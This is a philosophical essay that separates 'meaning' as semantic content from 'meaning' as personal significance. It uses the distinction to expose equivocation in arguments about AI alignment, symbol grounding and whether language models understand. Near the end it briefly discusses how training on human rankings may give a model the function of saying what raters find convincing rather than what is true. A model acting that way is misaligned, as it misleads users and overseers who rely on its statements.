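# Semantic meaning and personal significance in arguments about AI alignment

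## Two senses of "meaning" in arguments about AI

The word "meaning" can stand for what an expression says or refers to, or for what matters to someone. People use both senses when they argue about whether a machine connects its words to the world, whether it understands them, and whether it will act in line with human values. Suppose a hospital sends out the message "The scan is on Thursday." A clerk reads it and books a room, while the patient sleeps badly because the scan will show whether her tumour has come back. Both learn the same fact from the message, and the patient's fear would make no difference to how it should be translated into French. Yet anyone would understand a friend of hers who said that the message means far more to her than to the clerk.

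### Content, significance and speaker meaning

Semantic meaning is the content of an expression, or what it says or refers to in a language. It is a three-place relation, in which an expression *e* has a content *c* in a language *L*. The language must be specified because the same letters can have different contents in different languages ("gift" means a present in English and poison in German). A semantic theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses the term, assigns contents to the expressions of one language, and no two languages share such a theory. The context of use also matters, since "the scan" and "Thursday" pick out a particular scan and a particular day only on a given occasion. The clerk and the patient share the occasion, so context makes no difference between them.

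Reference, the relation between an expression and what it is about, is only part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from W. V. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. The phrases "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" then apply to the same creatures, but "every animal with a heart has a heart" is trivial, while "every animal with a heart has kidneys" is informative. Someone can believe the first and have no opinion on the second. A theory that records only what expressions apply to therefore misses a difference in meaning between the two sentences.

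Personal significance is the way something matters to a particular person at a particular time. It also has three places, for a thing, a person and a time, but none for a language. The thing may be a sentence, a watch or a diagnosis. Significance varies from person to person, and to the clerk the message matters as a small job to do before lunch. It also varies over time. A year later, after a clear result, the patient may come across the message on her phone and feel very little, although what it said on the day it arrived has not changed.

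The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) lists several tests for whether a word has more than one sense. One is to build a sentence that looks like a contradiction and see whether it could be true. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" could not be true, but "That bank isn't a bank" could be if it refers to a river bank. "The message meant the same to both of them, and it didn't mean the same to both of them" is awkward English, but it is true of the clerk and the patient. Such judgements are only evidence, and they are harder to trust in philosophical cases.

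Speaker meaning, a third sense, lies between these two. It is what someone intends to get across by an utterance, which may differ from what the words mean. Suppose the patient rings to ask whether she can fly to Lisbon on Wednesday night, and the clerk answers, "The scan is on Thursday." The clerk means that she can't go, but the sentence itself doesn't mean that, and he could add "but we can move it" without contradicting himself. The philosopher Paul Grice made this kind of case famous. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone tells a driver who is low on petrol that there is a station around the corner, and the driver gathers that it is open. The speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding that he doesn't know whether it is.

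Grice analysed speaker meaning as a set of intentions. A woman driving at night flashes her lights at an oncoming car. She means that the other car's lights are off if she intends its driver to believe this, to recognise that she intends it, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. He may still misunderstand her. *Meaning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that what speakers intend can differ both from the conventional meaning of their words and from how hearers interpret them.

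What the clerk meant can be true or false, like the content of a sentence, but it also belongs to one person on one occasion, like significance. Still, the clerk can mean that the patient must stay at home without caring whether she does. Grice hoped to explain the meanings of sentences through the intentions of the people who use them. If he was right, semantic meaning depends on minds that intend things, but showing that anything must matter to those minds would take a further argument.

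### Language models, value alignment and functional goals

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the most common type, which receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates which token is most likely to come next. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts them slightly to reduce the gap between the guess and the actual next token, and it repeats this over billions of steps. This objective does not favour text that is true, useful or inoffensive, so developers usually train the model further. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings and use its scores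 to adjust the first.

Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with what people value or ought to value. Training on human rankings is one attempt at it. The definition concerns how a system acts, and a system can act well without understanding people's values. A good pacemaker, for example, does what its wearer would want without representing any of her wants. A system might also describe her values accurately and still act against them.

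A functional goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not anything matters to the system. A chess program steers towards checkmate, and an observer can establish this by varying the opponent's moves and watching the program adapt. A stake is something a being can gain or lose from its own point of view. The patient has a stake in her scan. A scheduling program that keeps the scanner busy has the functional goal of few empty slots, but this doesn't settle whether the program has a stake in anything.

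### An argument with four terms

Here is a short argument, invented for the purpose:

1. Alignment requires grasping what is meaningful to people.
2. Language models grasp meaning.
3. So language models meet the requirement.

The conclusion credits language models with only one thing that alignment needs and leaves open whether they are aligned. Both premises have some plausibility, but the conclusion may not follow from them. An argument equivocates when it seems valid only because a word changes sense between its steps. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, death is the end of life, happiness is also the end of life, and so death and happiness are supposedly the same thing. "End" means a stopping point in the first premise and a purpose in the second.

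The substitution test reveals such a change by replacing each "meaning" in an argument, along with related words such as "meaningful", with "content" or "significance", and then checking whether the argument is still valid. The invented argument has two words to replace, each with two possible replacements, so it has four readings.

| Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Does the conclusion follow? | How the premises fare |
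|---|---|---|---|
| content | content | Yes | Plausible for a system that takes orders, but the requirement has shrunk to knowing what the orders say |
| significance | significance | Yes | Premise 2 is now a bold claim and needs evidence of its own |
| significance | content | No | Both have some plausibility |
| content | significance | No | Premise 2 is as bold as before, and the conclusion still does not follow |

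Anyone who finds the argument persuasive at first is probably reading it as in the third row, where both premises sound reasonable but the inference fails. A syllogism (an argument of the classical form, with two premises and a conclusion) has three terms. Here they should be "language models", "things that meet the requirement" and a middle term that joins them, "things that grasp meaning". But in the third row, premise 1 is about things that grasp what is significant to people, while premise 2 is about things that grasp the content of expressions. The argument therefore has four terms, and nothing joins the premises. This fault is well known in logic textbooks. The Fallacy Files' *Ambiguous Middle Term* describes it as two middle terms behind a single word, and Lander University's *Four Term Fallacy* adds that such an argument is, strictly speaking, not a syllogism.

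A further premise can repair it:

- Whatever grasps the content of what people say also grasps what is significant to them.

A linking premise states that semantic meaning requires, or brings with it, significance or caring. If this premise is added, the conclusion follows: language models grasp content, so they grasp significance, so they meet the requirement. But the premise needs its own defence. Palomar College's *Fallacies of Ambiguity* handles ambiguous arguments in much the same way, by stating the missing premise and assessing whether it is true. In its example, slugs as a group are important to forest ecology, so supposedly one must take care not to step on any. The argument needs the premise that slugs as a group are slugs taken individually, which is plainly false.

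The premise that links content to significance has some plausibility, because people use sentences to tell one another what matters to them. If the patient writes "I am dreading Thursday", a reader who grasps the content has learned something about the significance. "The scan is on Thursday" contains no such report, so a reader could understand it perfectly and have no idea how the scan matters to her. The "whatever" in the linking premise therefore looks too strong. A weaker premise, that grasping the content of what people say often gives some knowledge of what matters to them, is easier to defend but supports only a weaker conclusion.

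### Significant to whom?

For something to have significance, it must matter to someone. This is easy to miss because people also use phrases like "meaning for someone" to talk about semantic content. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what a symbol means "for a particular person or group", it is referring to users of a language, and the answer is a content. When a friend asks what a scan means for the patient, he wants to know how it bears on her life.

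"Meaningful to the machine" and "meaningful to its users" are separate claims. A widower may treasure his evening conversations with a chatbot, but this does not establish whether anything matters to the program. Conversely, a machine that did have a stake in something, such as its own continued running, might still be very bad at telling what its users care about. Users also differ from one another in what matters to them. A scan may matter to a patient for its diagnosis and to the hospital's accountant for its cost, so requiring a machine to grasp what is meaningful to people does not settle whose concerns come first.

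In the middle of a dispute, the discussion can shift unnoticed from what matters to one party to what matters to another. Premise 1 of the invented argument concerns what matters to people. A critic who answers that nothing is meaningful to a machine is talking about what matters to the machine, and has not yet addressed the premise. The reply becomes relevant if the critic adds that only a being to which something matters can grasp what matters to others, but that new claim needs its own support.

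Premises that link the two senses can therefore differ in whose significance they concern. An optimist about language models may hold that a system that understands what people say also understands what matters to them. A sceptic may hold that a system can understand content only if something matters to the system itself, and may argue that a machine understands nothing because nothing matters to it. These claims are independent, so evidence that a model predicts its users' concerns well would support the optimist's premise but do little to settle whether understanding requires something to matter to the model.

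### Slips and argued links

Loose wording on this point is easy to find. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, has a short entry on symbol grounding, which is the task of connecting a system's symbols to the things they are about without relying on an outside interpreter. The entry's first sentence begins with the link between symbols and "real-world referents", which is a matter of semantic meaning, but later in the same sentence the goal is "meaningful understanding". The next sentence concerns the meaning "of objects, concepts, and events in the world", and according to the last, machines without grounding cannot acquire the "rich and complex meanings" that intelligent behaviour needs. But a scan, unlike the word "scan", has no referent. Most people asked for the meaning of an event would explain what follows from it or why it matters.

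The substitution test helps here too. With "content" in place of "meanings", the last sentence becomes the recognisable thesis that ungrounded symbols lack the content needed for language processing, image recognition and decision-making. If the word is "significance" instead, the sentence means that a machine cannot recognise images unless things have rich and complex significance for it, which few people would assert without a long argument. The charitable reading is semantic throughout. None of the entry's conclusions depends on the other sense, so the fault is in the wording. A reader might still conclude that a grounded machine would appreciate what events mean to the people who live through them, and nothing in the entry supports that.

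Other methods closely resemble this test. *Rationalist Taboo*, from LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, recommends banning a troublesome word together with its synonyms, so that people have to spell out what they mean. This is stricter than swapping one word for another, and sometimes that helps, because "significance" is also ambiguous. People do speak of the significance of a word when they mean its content. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the "method of elimination", in which the parties to a dispute stop using the contested word and look for something they still disagree about. His opening example, from William James, is a dispute over whether a man who circles a tree goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. Once each party has explained which kind of "going round" they mean, they have nothing left to argue over. A dispute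 about free will may go differently, since two people who give up the phrase may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in a world where earlier causes settle every choice.

An author who moves from "meaning" as content to "meaning" as significance may not have noticed the change, in which case the argument fails once each sense has its own word. Or the author may accept the separate words and argue, with reasons, that nothing can have content for a system to which nothing matters. That argument links the two senses, so a charge of equivocation would be mistaken. Some will go further and object that "content" and "significance" divide what is really one thing. Chalmers allows for a difficulty of this kind when he grants that a few terms may express concepts so basic that, without those terms, no words are left in which to state a real disagreement. A charitable reader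 therefore asks, before objecting, whether the author has given or would accept a premise linking the two senses. If so, the objection has to address that premise and the reasons for it.

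## Whether "meaning" names one thing or two

Some philosophers have divided "meaning" into two senses, some into three and some into sixteen, while others hold that a single idea underlies every use. If the latter are right, a person who moves from a sentence's semantic meaning to its personal significance may still be discussing the same thing, and the charge of equivocation looks weaker.

### Earlier divisions

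In *What Is Meaning?* (1903), the self-taught English philosopher Victoria Welby divided "meaning" into sense, meaning and significance. The sense of a word is the way people use it in given circumstances. Its meaning is what the user intends to convey. Its significance is its importance, emotional force, and moral and social bearing. Welby's "meaning" is therefore close to speaker meaning. Her "significance" is broader than personal significance, because a word can have a moral or social bearing that no particular person feels.

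C. K. Ogden, who had corresponded with Welby as a student, and the critic I. A. Richards counted many more senses of "meaning". *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923) lists sixteen main definitions, most of them from the writings of philosophers. They include the other words that a dictionary puts beside a word, the thing the user of a symbol refers to, and the thing he ought to be referring to. Others are the practical consequences of a thing in our future experience, the emotion that anything arouses, and the place of anything in a system. Some of these are versions of semantic meaning, and the emotion a thing arouses comes close to personal significance. A thing's place in a system is neither, so "content" and "significance" don't cover every sense of the English word.

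Paul Grice made a different division in his 1957 article "Meaning". A child's spots mean measles, which Grice called natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, which he called non-natural meaning. Saying that the spots mean measles but the child doesn't have measles is a contradiction. However, the conductor can ring three times by mistake on a half-empty bus, and the rings still mean that it is full. The conductor also meant something by ringing, which can be put in quotation marks, while nobody meant anything by the spots.

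Personal significance fits neither of Grice's two kinds of meaning. A watch that means a lot to its owner does not show that something is the case, as spots do, and it has no message to put in quotation marks. Grice's example "Those spots didn't mean anything to me, but to the doctor they meant measles" is easy to misread, but it concerns what each person could infer, not who was upset. His example of the recent budget meaning a hard year ahead concerns consequences. A question about what the scan means for the patient may also ask for consequences, such as time off work or a second operation, which would follow even if she had stopped caring about anything.

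*Natural Meaning for Natural Language* disputes Grice's line between natural and non-natural meaning. It argues that instruments that display information in conventional symbols or in words at least blur the boundary. A car that shows "door open" on its dashboard would be an example. A switch in the door causes the display, much as fire causes smoke, but the display is in English. If language does shade into natural signs, semantic meaning is closer to smoke and spots than Grice thought. Whether the open door matters to anyone is still a separate question.

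In *The Aims of Interpretation*, the literary theorist E. D. Hirsch distinguishes a text's "meaning" from its "significance". He takes its meaning to be its whole verbal meaning, and its significance to be that meaning in relation to any context beyond it, such as another person's mind, a later period or a wider subject. Personal significance is therefore only one kind of significance in Hirsch's sense. A historian who compares the hospital's message with a century of appointment letters learns something about the message's significance, even if the comparison matters to nobody.

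Hirsch used the distinction to defend the possibility of knowledge in interpretation. Readers in different centuries bring different concerns to a text, and if its meaning changed with each of them, no reading could be right or wrong. His main argument is that people recognise an inkwell they saw yesterday even though its surroundings are always changing, so they must be able to tell a content from its context. Followers of Martin Heidegger objected that the whole of a person's experience shapes each part of it, so no part can be isolated. Hirsch replied that this may be true of some experiences without being true of all. He added that anyone who accuses him of misreading Heidegger assumes that Heidegger's text has a meaning to get wrong. This reply is fair and suggests that his critics also treat meanings as stable, but it doesn't show that meanings are free of feeling or value.

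Hirsch grants that feeling, tone, mood and value belong to "meaning in its fullest sense", and that nobody can have a meaning without the affect or value that goes with it. But the feeling he describes goes with how the text presents its subject. Suppose a reviewer writes that a novelist "has once again spared us the trouble of thinking". Anyone who misses the contempt has misread the sentence, so the contempt is part of what it means. The novelist may be hurt, her rival delighted and the proofreader concerned only with the spelling, though all three have read it correctly. (Whether understanding a word like "good" takes more than recognising such an attitude is a separate question.) Hirsch therefore counts some feeling as part of meaning, but not how much the sentence matters to each reader.

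### Why "the meaning of life" once seemed confused

For much of the twentieth century, many analytic philosophers thought that the question "What is the meaning of life?" rested on a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* connects this suspicion with logical positivism, which counted a statement as meaningful only if it was true by definition or testable by observation. On this view, only words and sentences can have meaning, not objects, events or lives. Someone who asks what life means may be expressing awe that anything exists rather than asking a question that has an answer.

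The argument for dismissing the question of whether a life has meaning is that only expressions have meaning, a life is not an expression, and so a life has no meaning. If "meaning" refers to semantic content, the argument is valid, but it shows only that lives have no semantic content, and the questioner never claimed they did. If "meaning" refers to personal significance, the first premise is false, because a friendship is not an expression but can have great significance. The argument refutes the questioner only if "meaning" refers to content in the premises and significance in the conclusion, so the philosophers who suspected others of being confused about the word were probably confused about it themselves.

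The view became less popular as philosophers looked at how people use "mean" outside the study of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts everyday uses into three groups: making sense, purpose and significance. Someone who comes home to a ransacked house and asks "What is the meaning of this?" is sensibly asking for an explanation, even though the house is not a piece of language. The groups overlap. Someone who asks "What did you mean by that face?" may want to know what the face expressed or what it was supposed to achieve.

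Robert Nozick's 1981 work helped make the meaning of life a respectable subject, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) dates a distinct analytic field to about the 1980s. It also notes that people have talked of life's "meaning" for only about 250 years. But Aristotle wrote about the human function, and Ecclesiastes is about futility. Since a similar concern could be raised without the word "meaning", it can't depend on a confusion about that word.

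Most philosophers who write about meaning in life now treat it as a kind of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take it to be good for its own sake, to come in degrees, and to differ from both happiness and moral rightness. It also differs from personal significance. Many people would say that the reception of Van Gogh's paintings after he died added to the meaning of his life, although nothing mattered to him by then. Something can also matter greatly to a person without making his life any better, such as a grudge he nurses for forty years.

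### Proposals for a single sense

The philosopher Michael Prinzing offers a formula for all these uses. According to *The Meaning of 'Life's Meaning'*, X means Y if and only if Y is a correct interpretation of X, and an interpretation is correct if it correctly answers an interpretive question. The formula therefore involves X, Y and the question. If someone asks what the hospital's message says, the correct answer is that the scan is on Thursday. If someone asks how it bears on the patient's life, a correct answer is that she will soon know whether her tumour has come back. Both answers count as meanings of the message. *The Ethics Of Meaning*, a dissertation, makes a similar attempt to explain natural, cultural, linguistic, literary and ethical meaning by its role in the practice of interpretation.

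Prinzing's formula is harder to apply to amounts of meaning. "What does the watch mean to him?" can be answered "A great deal", which is not obviously an interpretation of a watch. A defender could reply that "It is the last thing he would sell" also answers an interpretive question. But if that answer is correct, it is because the watch already mattered to him, whether or not anyone had tried to interpret it. The formula covers true descriptions of significance, but the significance itself does not seem to be an interpretation of anything.

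In an abstract listed in PhilPeople's *Charles Repp*, Charles Repp observes that talk of meaning in life has become respectable, but that most theorists still keep it apart from other kinds of meaning. He instead connects it to the relation in which smoke means fire and a frown means sadness, which is roughly Grice's natural meaning. Metz (2019), in *Recent Work on the Meaning of “Life’s Meaning”*, summarises this as the view that a person lives meaningfully to the extent that he perceives what things are signs of, as Sherlock Holmes does when he solves a crime. In a religious version, people would see the natural world as a sign of the supernatural. In an aesthetic version, a painter might convey the significance of a war.

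Others explain meaning as intelligibility. Thomas (2019), in *Meaningfulness as Sensefulness*, builds on work by Joshua Seachris and argues that "meaning" is equivalent to "sense" for lives as well as for words. A man who finds a stranger sitting in his office and asks "What is the meaning of this?" wants information that would make sense of the scene. People who ask for the meaning of life want the same kind of information on a larger scale. Thomas holds that meanings are connections, so fire can mean smoke (its effect), lightning (its origin) or a cooked dinner (its use). On his account, how meaningful a life is depends on how rich certain of its features are, multiplied by how intelligible they are.

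Metz makes three objections to treating these accounts as definitions of meaning in life. One is that some philosophers believe the ultimate source of life's meaning is ineffable. They may be mistaken, but they don't contradict themselves, as they would if "meaning" simply meant information that makes sense of life. This objection counts against intelligibility as a definition, but it could still be the best theory of meaning in life.

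Another difficulty concerns lives that nobody interprets. Suppose that someone other than Shakespeare wrote the plays and that no one ever found out. The author is dead and can no longer perceive any signs, and the public has been making sense of the wrong man's life. Yet the author's life plausibly still gained meaning from the plays' influence. This is a serious problem for Repp, whose account requires someone to perceive the signs. Thomas's account fits this case better, because a life can be intelligible without anyone having understood it.

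Metz's remaining objection counts against both of them. When a man hears a child screaming in a burning house, runs in and saves her, Metz argues that the meaning lies in the act and its effects, since the rescuer may never reflect on what he did or fit it into a story about himself. We can add a neighbour who hears the same screams and draws the same conclusion but stays on the lawn. He has read the signs just as well, and he may tell a coherent story about his evening, so the rescue must have added something other than a better interpretation to the first man's life. Metz would keep a value-neutral definition of "life's meaning" for work on intelligibility and a separate one that includes value.

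Thomas's account also has to use the idea of mattering. Fire is connected with countless things, and so is any life. To say which connections make up the meaning of life, Thomas appeals to questions that are salient to the person asking, such as Seachris's examples of why anything exists, why there is suffering and whether death is final. These questions are salient because people care about the answers. So even if the meaning of life is information, personal significance helps determine which information.

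Brooks (2021), in *The Meaning of Life*, instead takes existential meaning to consist of valuable connections to things of value, an idea he draws mainly from Nozick. This account suits the rescue very well, but it is hard to extend to language, because "gravel" refers to gravel whether or not that connection, or the gravel itself, has any value.

### What people go by when they call their lives meaningful

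Psychologists have studied this question by asking people about their own lives. Many now divide the experience of meaning in life into coherence, purpose and mattering. Costin and Vignoles (2020), in *Meaning is about mattering*, define coherence as the feeling of making sense of one's experiences, and purpose as the feeling of having an aim in life and working towards it. Mattering is the feeling that one's actions make a difference in the world and that life is worth living. They tested which of these feelings people rely on when they judge their lives meaningful. If by "meaning" people mostly meant intelligibility, they should rely heavily on coherence.

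Costin and Vignoles ran three studies. In the first, 314 social-media users rated statements such as "My life as a whole has meaning" on a seven-point scale. The researchers settled on four statements for each feeling and four for the overall judgement, and worded half of them negatively so that a habit of agreeing with everything would not distort the results. A statistical model that kept the three feelings and the overall judgement separate fitted the answers much better than one that merged them. The second study surveyed 168 students and reached 126 of them again a month later. The third, which was registered in advance, had 442 participants from an online panel, 326 of whom answered both times.

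The figures below are standardised coefficients. Each is the difference in the judgement, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in one feeling when the other two feelings are held fixed. The first study also controlled for mood, and the later ones controlled for each person's earlier judgement.

| Feeling | Study 1, same occasion | Study 2, a month later | Study 3, a month later |
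|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Purpose | 0.38 (significant) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Mattering | 0.31 (significant) | 0.22 (significant) | 0.21 (significant) |

Mattering was the only feeling that predicted later judgements in both follow-ups, but its lead over purpose is less secure than the table suggests. In the third study, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for mattering (0.10 to 0.32) and purpose (−0.05 to 0.18) overlap. Costin and Vignoles also allow that coherence may act over a period other than a month, or too automatically for a questionnaire to detect. Their statements about mattering leaned towards the cosmic, with references to the vastness of the universe, but *Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life* (2025) reports that feeling important to other people contributes at least as much to a sense of meaning. In one of its experiments,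 strengthening that feeling made people see their lives as more meaningful.

These results make it doubtful that people who call their lives meaningful are mainly reporting that their lives make sense. Thomas cites contrary evidence, including an experiment in which people rated their lives as less meaningful after seeing random patterns. He infers that meaning and coherence are the same concept, or closely related ones. But that experiment shows only that coherence influences the ratings. Good moods influence them too, and that doesn't make meaning the same thing as a good mood. Thomas could fairly answer that the surveys don't refute him either, since he is analysing a concept, and his account includes a life's purposes and effects among the things that need to make sense.

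Mattering in these studies also differs from personal significance. It is the feeling that one's own life matters, whereas personal significance concerns what matters to a person. For example, someone can be devoted to his allotment yet convinced that his life makes no difference to anybody.

### Tests for ambiguity

The example of the clerk and the patient is one piece of evidence for two senses, since the message could mean the same to both of them and also not mean the same. We can also test for two senses by using a word once and applying it to two things. "The cashier is on his way to the bank, and so is the otter" is a joke because "so is" repeats whatever "bank" meant the first time. Suppose a woman inherits her father's watch, which has a Greek motto on the back. She reads Greek and finds the motto trite, but she treasures the watch. "The motto means something to her, and so does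 the watch" sounds as if both were dear to her. A speaker who used that sentence to say that she understands the motto and loves the watch would be making a pun, and "The motto means 'hasten slowly' and a great deal to her" is even more awkward.

Comparisons also separate the two senses of "mean". One of a person's watches can mean more to her than another. Even if somebody said that "Snow is white" means more than "Grass is green", a hearer would take this to be about personal significance rather than how much content each sentence has.

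Other evidence suggests that the senses are related. "Light" has two unconnected senses with different opposites, "heavy" and "dark". But "meaningless" is the opposite in both of our cases, and can describe a string of gibberish or the last match of the season when one team has already won the league. Saul Kripke proposed that if a word is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, we should expect some other languages to have separate, unrelated words for its senses. Thomas uses this kind of evidence, noting that Spanish, French and German all use a word for "sense" in their phrases for "the meaning of life" (*el sentido de la vida*, *le sens de la vie* and *der Sinn des Lebens*). He takes this to show that the English word has the same use in both contexts.

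The translations don't all support him. A German speaker would usually ask for the *Bedeutung* of a word and the *Sinn* of life, which is some evidence of two senses. But *Bedeutung* can also mean importance, and Germans ordinarily say *das bedeutet mir viel* for "that means a lot to me". Spanish speakers can say *significa mucho para mí*. So several languages use related words for content and importance, though they are neighbours that have borrowed from one another for centuries. The best explanation is probably that "meaning" has distinct but related senses, as "healthy" does when people apply it to a person, a diet and a complexion. These uses are connected, but an unhealthy person can still have a healthy diet.

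### Whether each can vary without the other

The most important cases for later arguments are those in which something has content but no personal significance, or the reverse. A tide table for a harbour that silted up a century ago still gives exact times, but nobody wants to know them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the reverse, a grandmother's necklace that matters to its owner but has no linguistic content. Repp might treat the necklace as a sign of the grandmother, because she wore it. Her gas bill is also a sign of her, and tells one more about how she lived, but it doesn't matter to her granddaughter. Some cases don't involve signs at all. Metz discusses the philosopher Wim de Muijnck, who counts whatever matters to a sentient being as meaningful and accepts that a sandwich is meaningful because it invites eating.

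Content and significance often affect each other. The hospital's message matters to the patient because of what it says, and she might read it more carefully than the clerk does because it matters to her. Content and significance can still vary independently, which means only that neither determines the other. The same message matters differently to the clerk and the patient, and two letters with quite different contents, such as a declaration of love and a note about boots, can matter equally to the widow who keeps them.

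An argument that moves between semantic meaning and personal significance needs a premise linking them, whether or not "meaning" has a single sense. Suppose Prinzing's formula is correct and "meaning" always stands for correct answers to interpretive questions. One could then argue that alignment requires correct answers to interpretive questions, that language models give such answers, and that they therefore meet the requirement. Every word keeps the same sense throughout, but the first premise is about what matters to people and the second is about what sentences say. A system may be good at one kind of question and bad at the other, so the conclusion doesn't follow without the linking premise.

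Semantic meaning could still depend on personal significance even though the two vary independently. A musical note can be high or low at any volume, but with no volume there is no note, and so no pitch. Similarly, a being might need something to matter to it before any expression could have content for it, even if what matters to it never determines what that content is. Someone who holds this view can agree about the examples of the tide table, the necklace and the letters.

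## What connecting words to the world supplies, and what it leaves out

A printer can produce the words "The scan is on Thursday" although nothing in it connects them to scans. The clerk and the patient make that connection when they read the page. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine's symbols could have that connection without readers. Grounding a machine's symbols would not necessarily make it care about the things they name, or even share human values about them. Nor does it follow that a machine without grounded symbols cannot be aligned.

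### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), the classic statement of the problem, challenges the theory that the mind is a symbol system. Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, with explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system consistently, so that tokens stand for objects and strings of tokens describe how things are.

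But a system that people can interpret need not mean anything by itself. The words in a book are about horses only because readers know about horses, and Harnad thinks the same is true of a computer's symbols. (His other example is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules and doesn't understand a word.)

If you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, each string of characters you look up leads only to other strings, and you never reach one whose meaning you already know. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language. Code-breakers manage something similar because they know a language and can guess what an enemy or an ancient people would have written about. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, whose position is closer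 to that of a machine that has only symbols. In a note he adds that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help. That remark is more interesting now that developers train language models on a very similar body of text.

Not every word needs its own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words in its definition. Some definitions are circular, so nobody can learn the entire dictionary from definitions alone. But a learner who already knows a suitable set of words can learn all the others from their definitions.

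Harnad proposes that the starting set gets its meaning through the senses. When a horse comes into view, the system forms an "iconic" representation, an internal copy of the shape the horse casts on the retina. By comparing such copies, it can judge how alike two horses are. It can't yet identify horses this way, because horse shapes are too numerous and blend into those of mules and donkeys. To identify them, it needs a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from anything they might be confused with. A neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections, and the name "horse" then attaches to this representation. Once the system has "horse" and "stripes", it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description.

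Harnad requires a candidate system to meet the definition of a symbol system and to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A system could do all this for horses even if it made no difference to the system whether a horse was fed. Harnad also admits that meeting both requirements would not guarantee "subjective meaning".

Harnad has since drawn this line more firmly. His 2007 paper with P. Scherzer is titled "First, scale up to the robotic Turing test, then worry about feeling". The robotic Turing test is whether a machine can match people's dealings with the world as well as their conversation. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a recent exchange with two chatbots, he tells one of them that he is as confident that language models don't feel as he is that people do. He attributes the models' fluency to what they have absorbed from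 countless people whose own words are grounded, and to the structure of language at a very large scale. He finds this far more likely than that anything "matters" to the program.

"Subjective meaning" could refer to the experience of understanding a word or to personal significance. A system that felt nothing would presumably not care about anything, so if grounding doesn't guarantee feeling, it doesn't guarantee personal significance either.

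### Whether language models are grounded

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than with the symbols Harnad had in mind. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. This still relates words only to other words, so his question arises again. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) tries to answer it, and begins by separating five things researchers call grounding.

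| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system, such as a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, when two people check that they mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

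Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. They say this even of Harnad's sensory solution from 1990, since something still has to make a stored image an image of a dog. They imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime. A model that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have abundant sensorimotor grounding, but it would have learned from recordings, much as a language model learns from text. Harnad partly answers this by saying that sensory representations are connected to objects by causes and by a history of dealing with those objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière go on to require the same ingredients.

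Two ingredients for connecting words to the world come from philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things. One is a causal relation that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. This can't be enough, because it leaves no room for error, and a representation must be able to be wrong. The other is a history of learning or selection that gives a state a function. Some neurons in the visual cortex were selected for detecting edges, so if they respond when there is no edge, their response is an error.

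A language model gets the causal relation second-hand, through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it to someone who has never been near enriched uranium but has heard about it from others, and whose thoughts are still about uranium. The history is harder to supply, because basic training only rewards predicting the next token, and a model can succeed or fail at that whatever the facts about uranium are. But developers who then train a model on human rankings usually ask the raters to prefer truthful answers. Part of the training then depends on how the world is, and the model acquires the function of making true statements, so a false statement about uranium counts as a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt can set such a standard while the model works on that prompt.

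The weak point is the raters, who can only reward what seems true to them, so the training may give the model the function of saying what raters find convincing. On questions that raters can easily check, the convincing answers are also the true ones. On other questions the two may differ, and then it is unclear whether the model's function is to say what is true or what is convincing. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can have the function of representing something and still get it wrong most of the time, as prey animals do when they flee from rustling leaves. That is a good reply to the objection that the model makes too many errors, but it doesn't show that the standard was truth.

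Even if their argument succeeds, its conclusion is modest. They explicitly say that grounded states are not enough for understanding or knowledge; for example, neurons can detect edges without understanding them.

### Disagreement about what counts

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics*, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard (2025) sorts the views in this debate into five positions, according to whether models grasp relations between expressions (inferential semantics) or also relations between words and things (referential semantics). The first is that models have no semantics, and the second is that they have only the inferential kind. The third is that models also achieve reference because their internal structure matches the world's, and the fourth is that they achieve it by belonging to a chain of communication that leads back to things. The fifth, in which he places Coelho Mollo and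 Millière, is that only chatbots trained on human feedback achieve reference. Søgaard himself combines the third and fourth. He thinks structure is the natural way to fix the reference of colour words, and communication the natural way to fix that of proper names.

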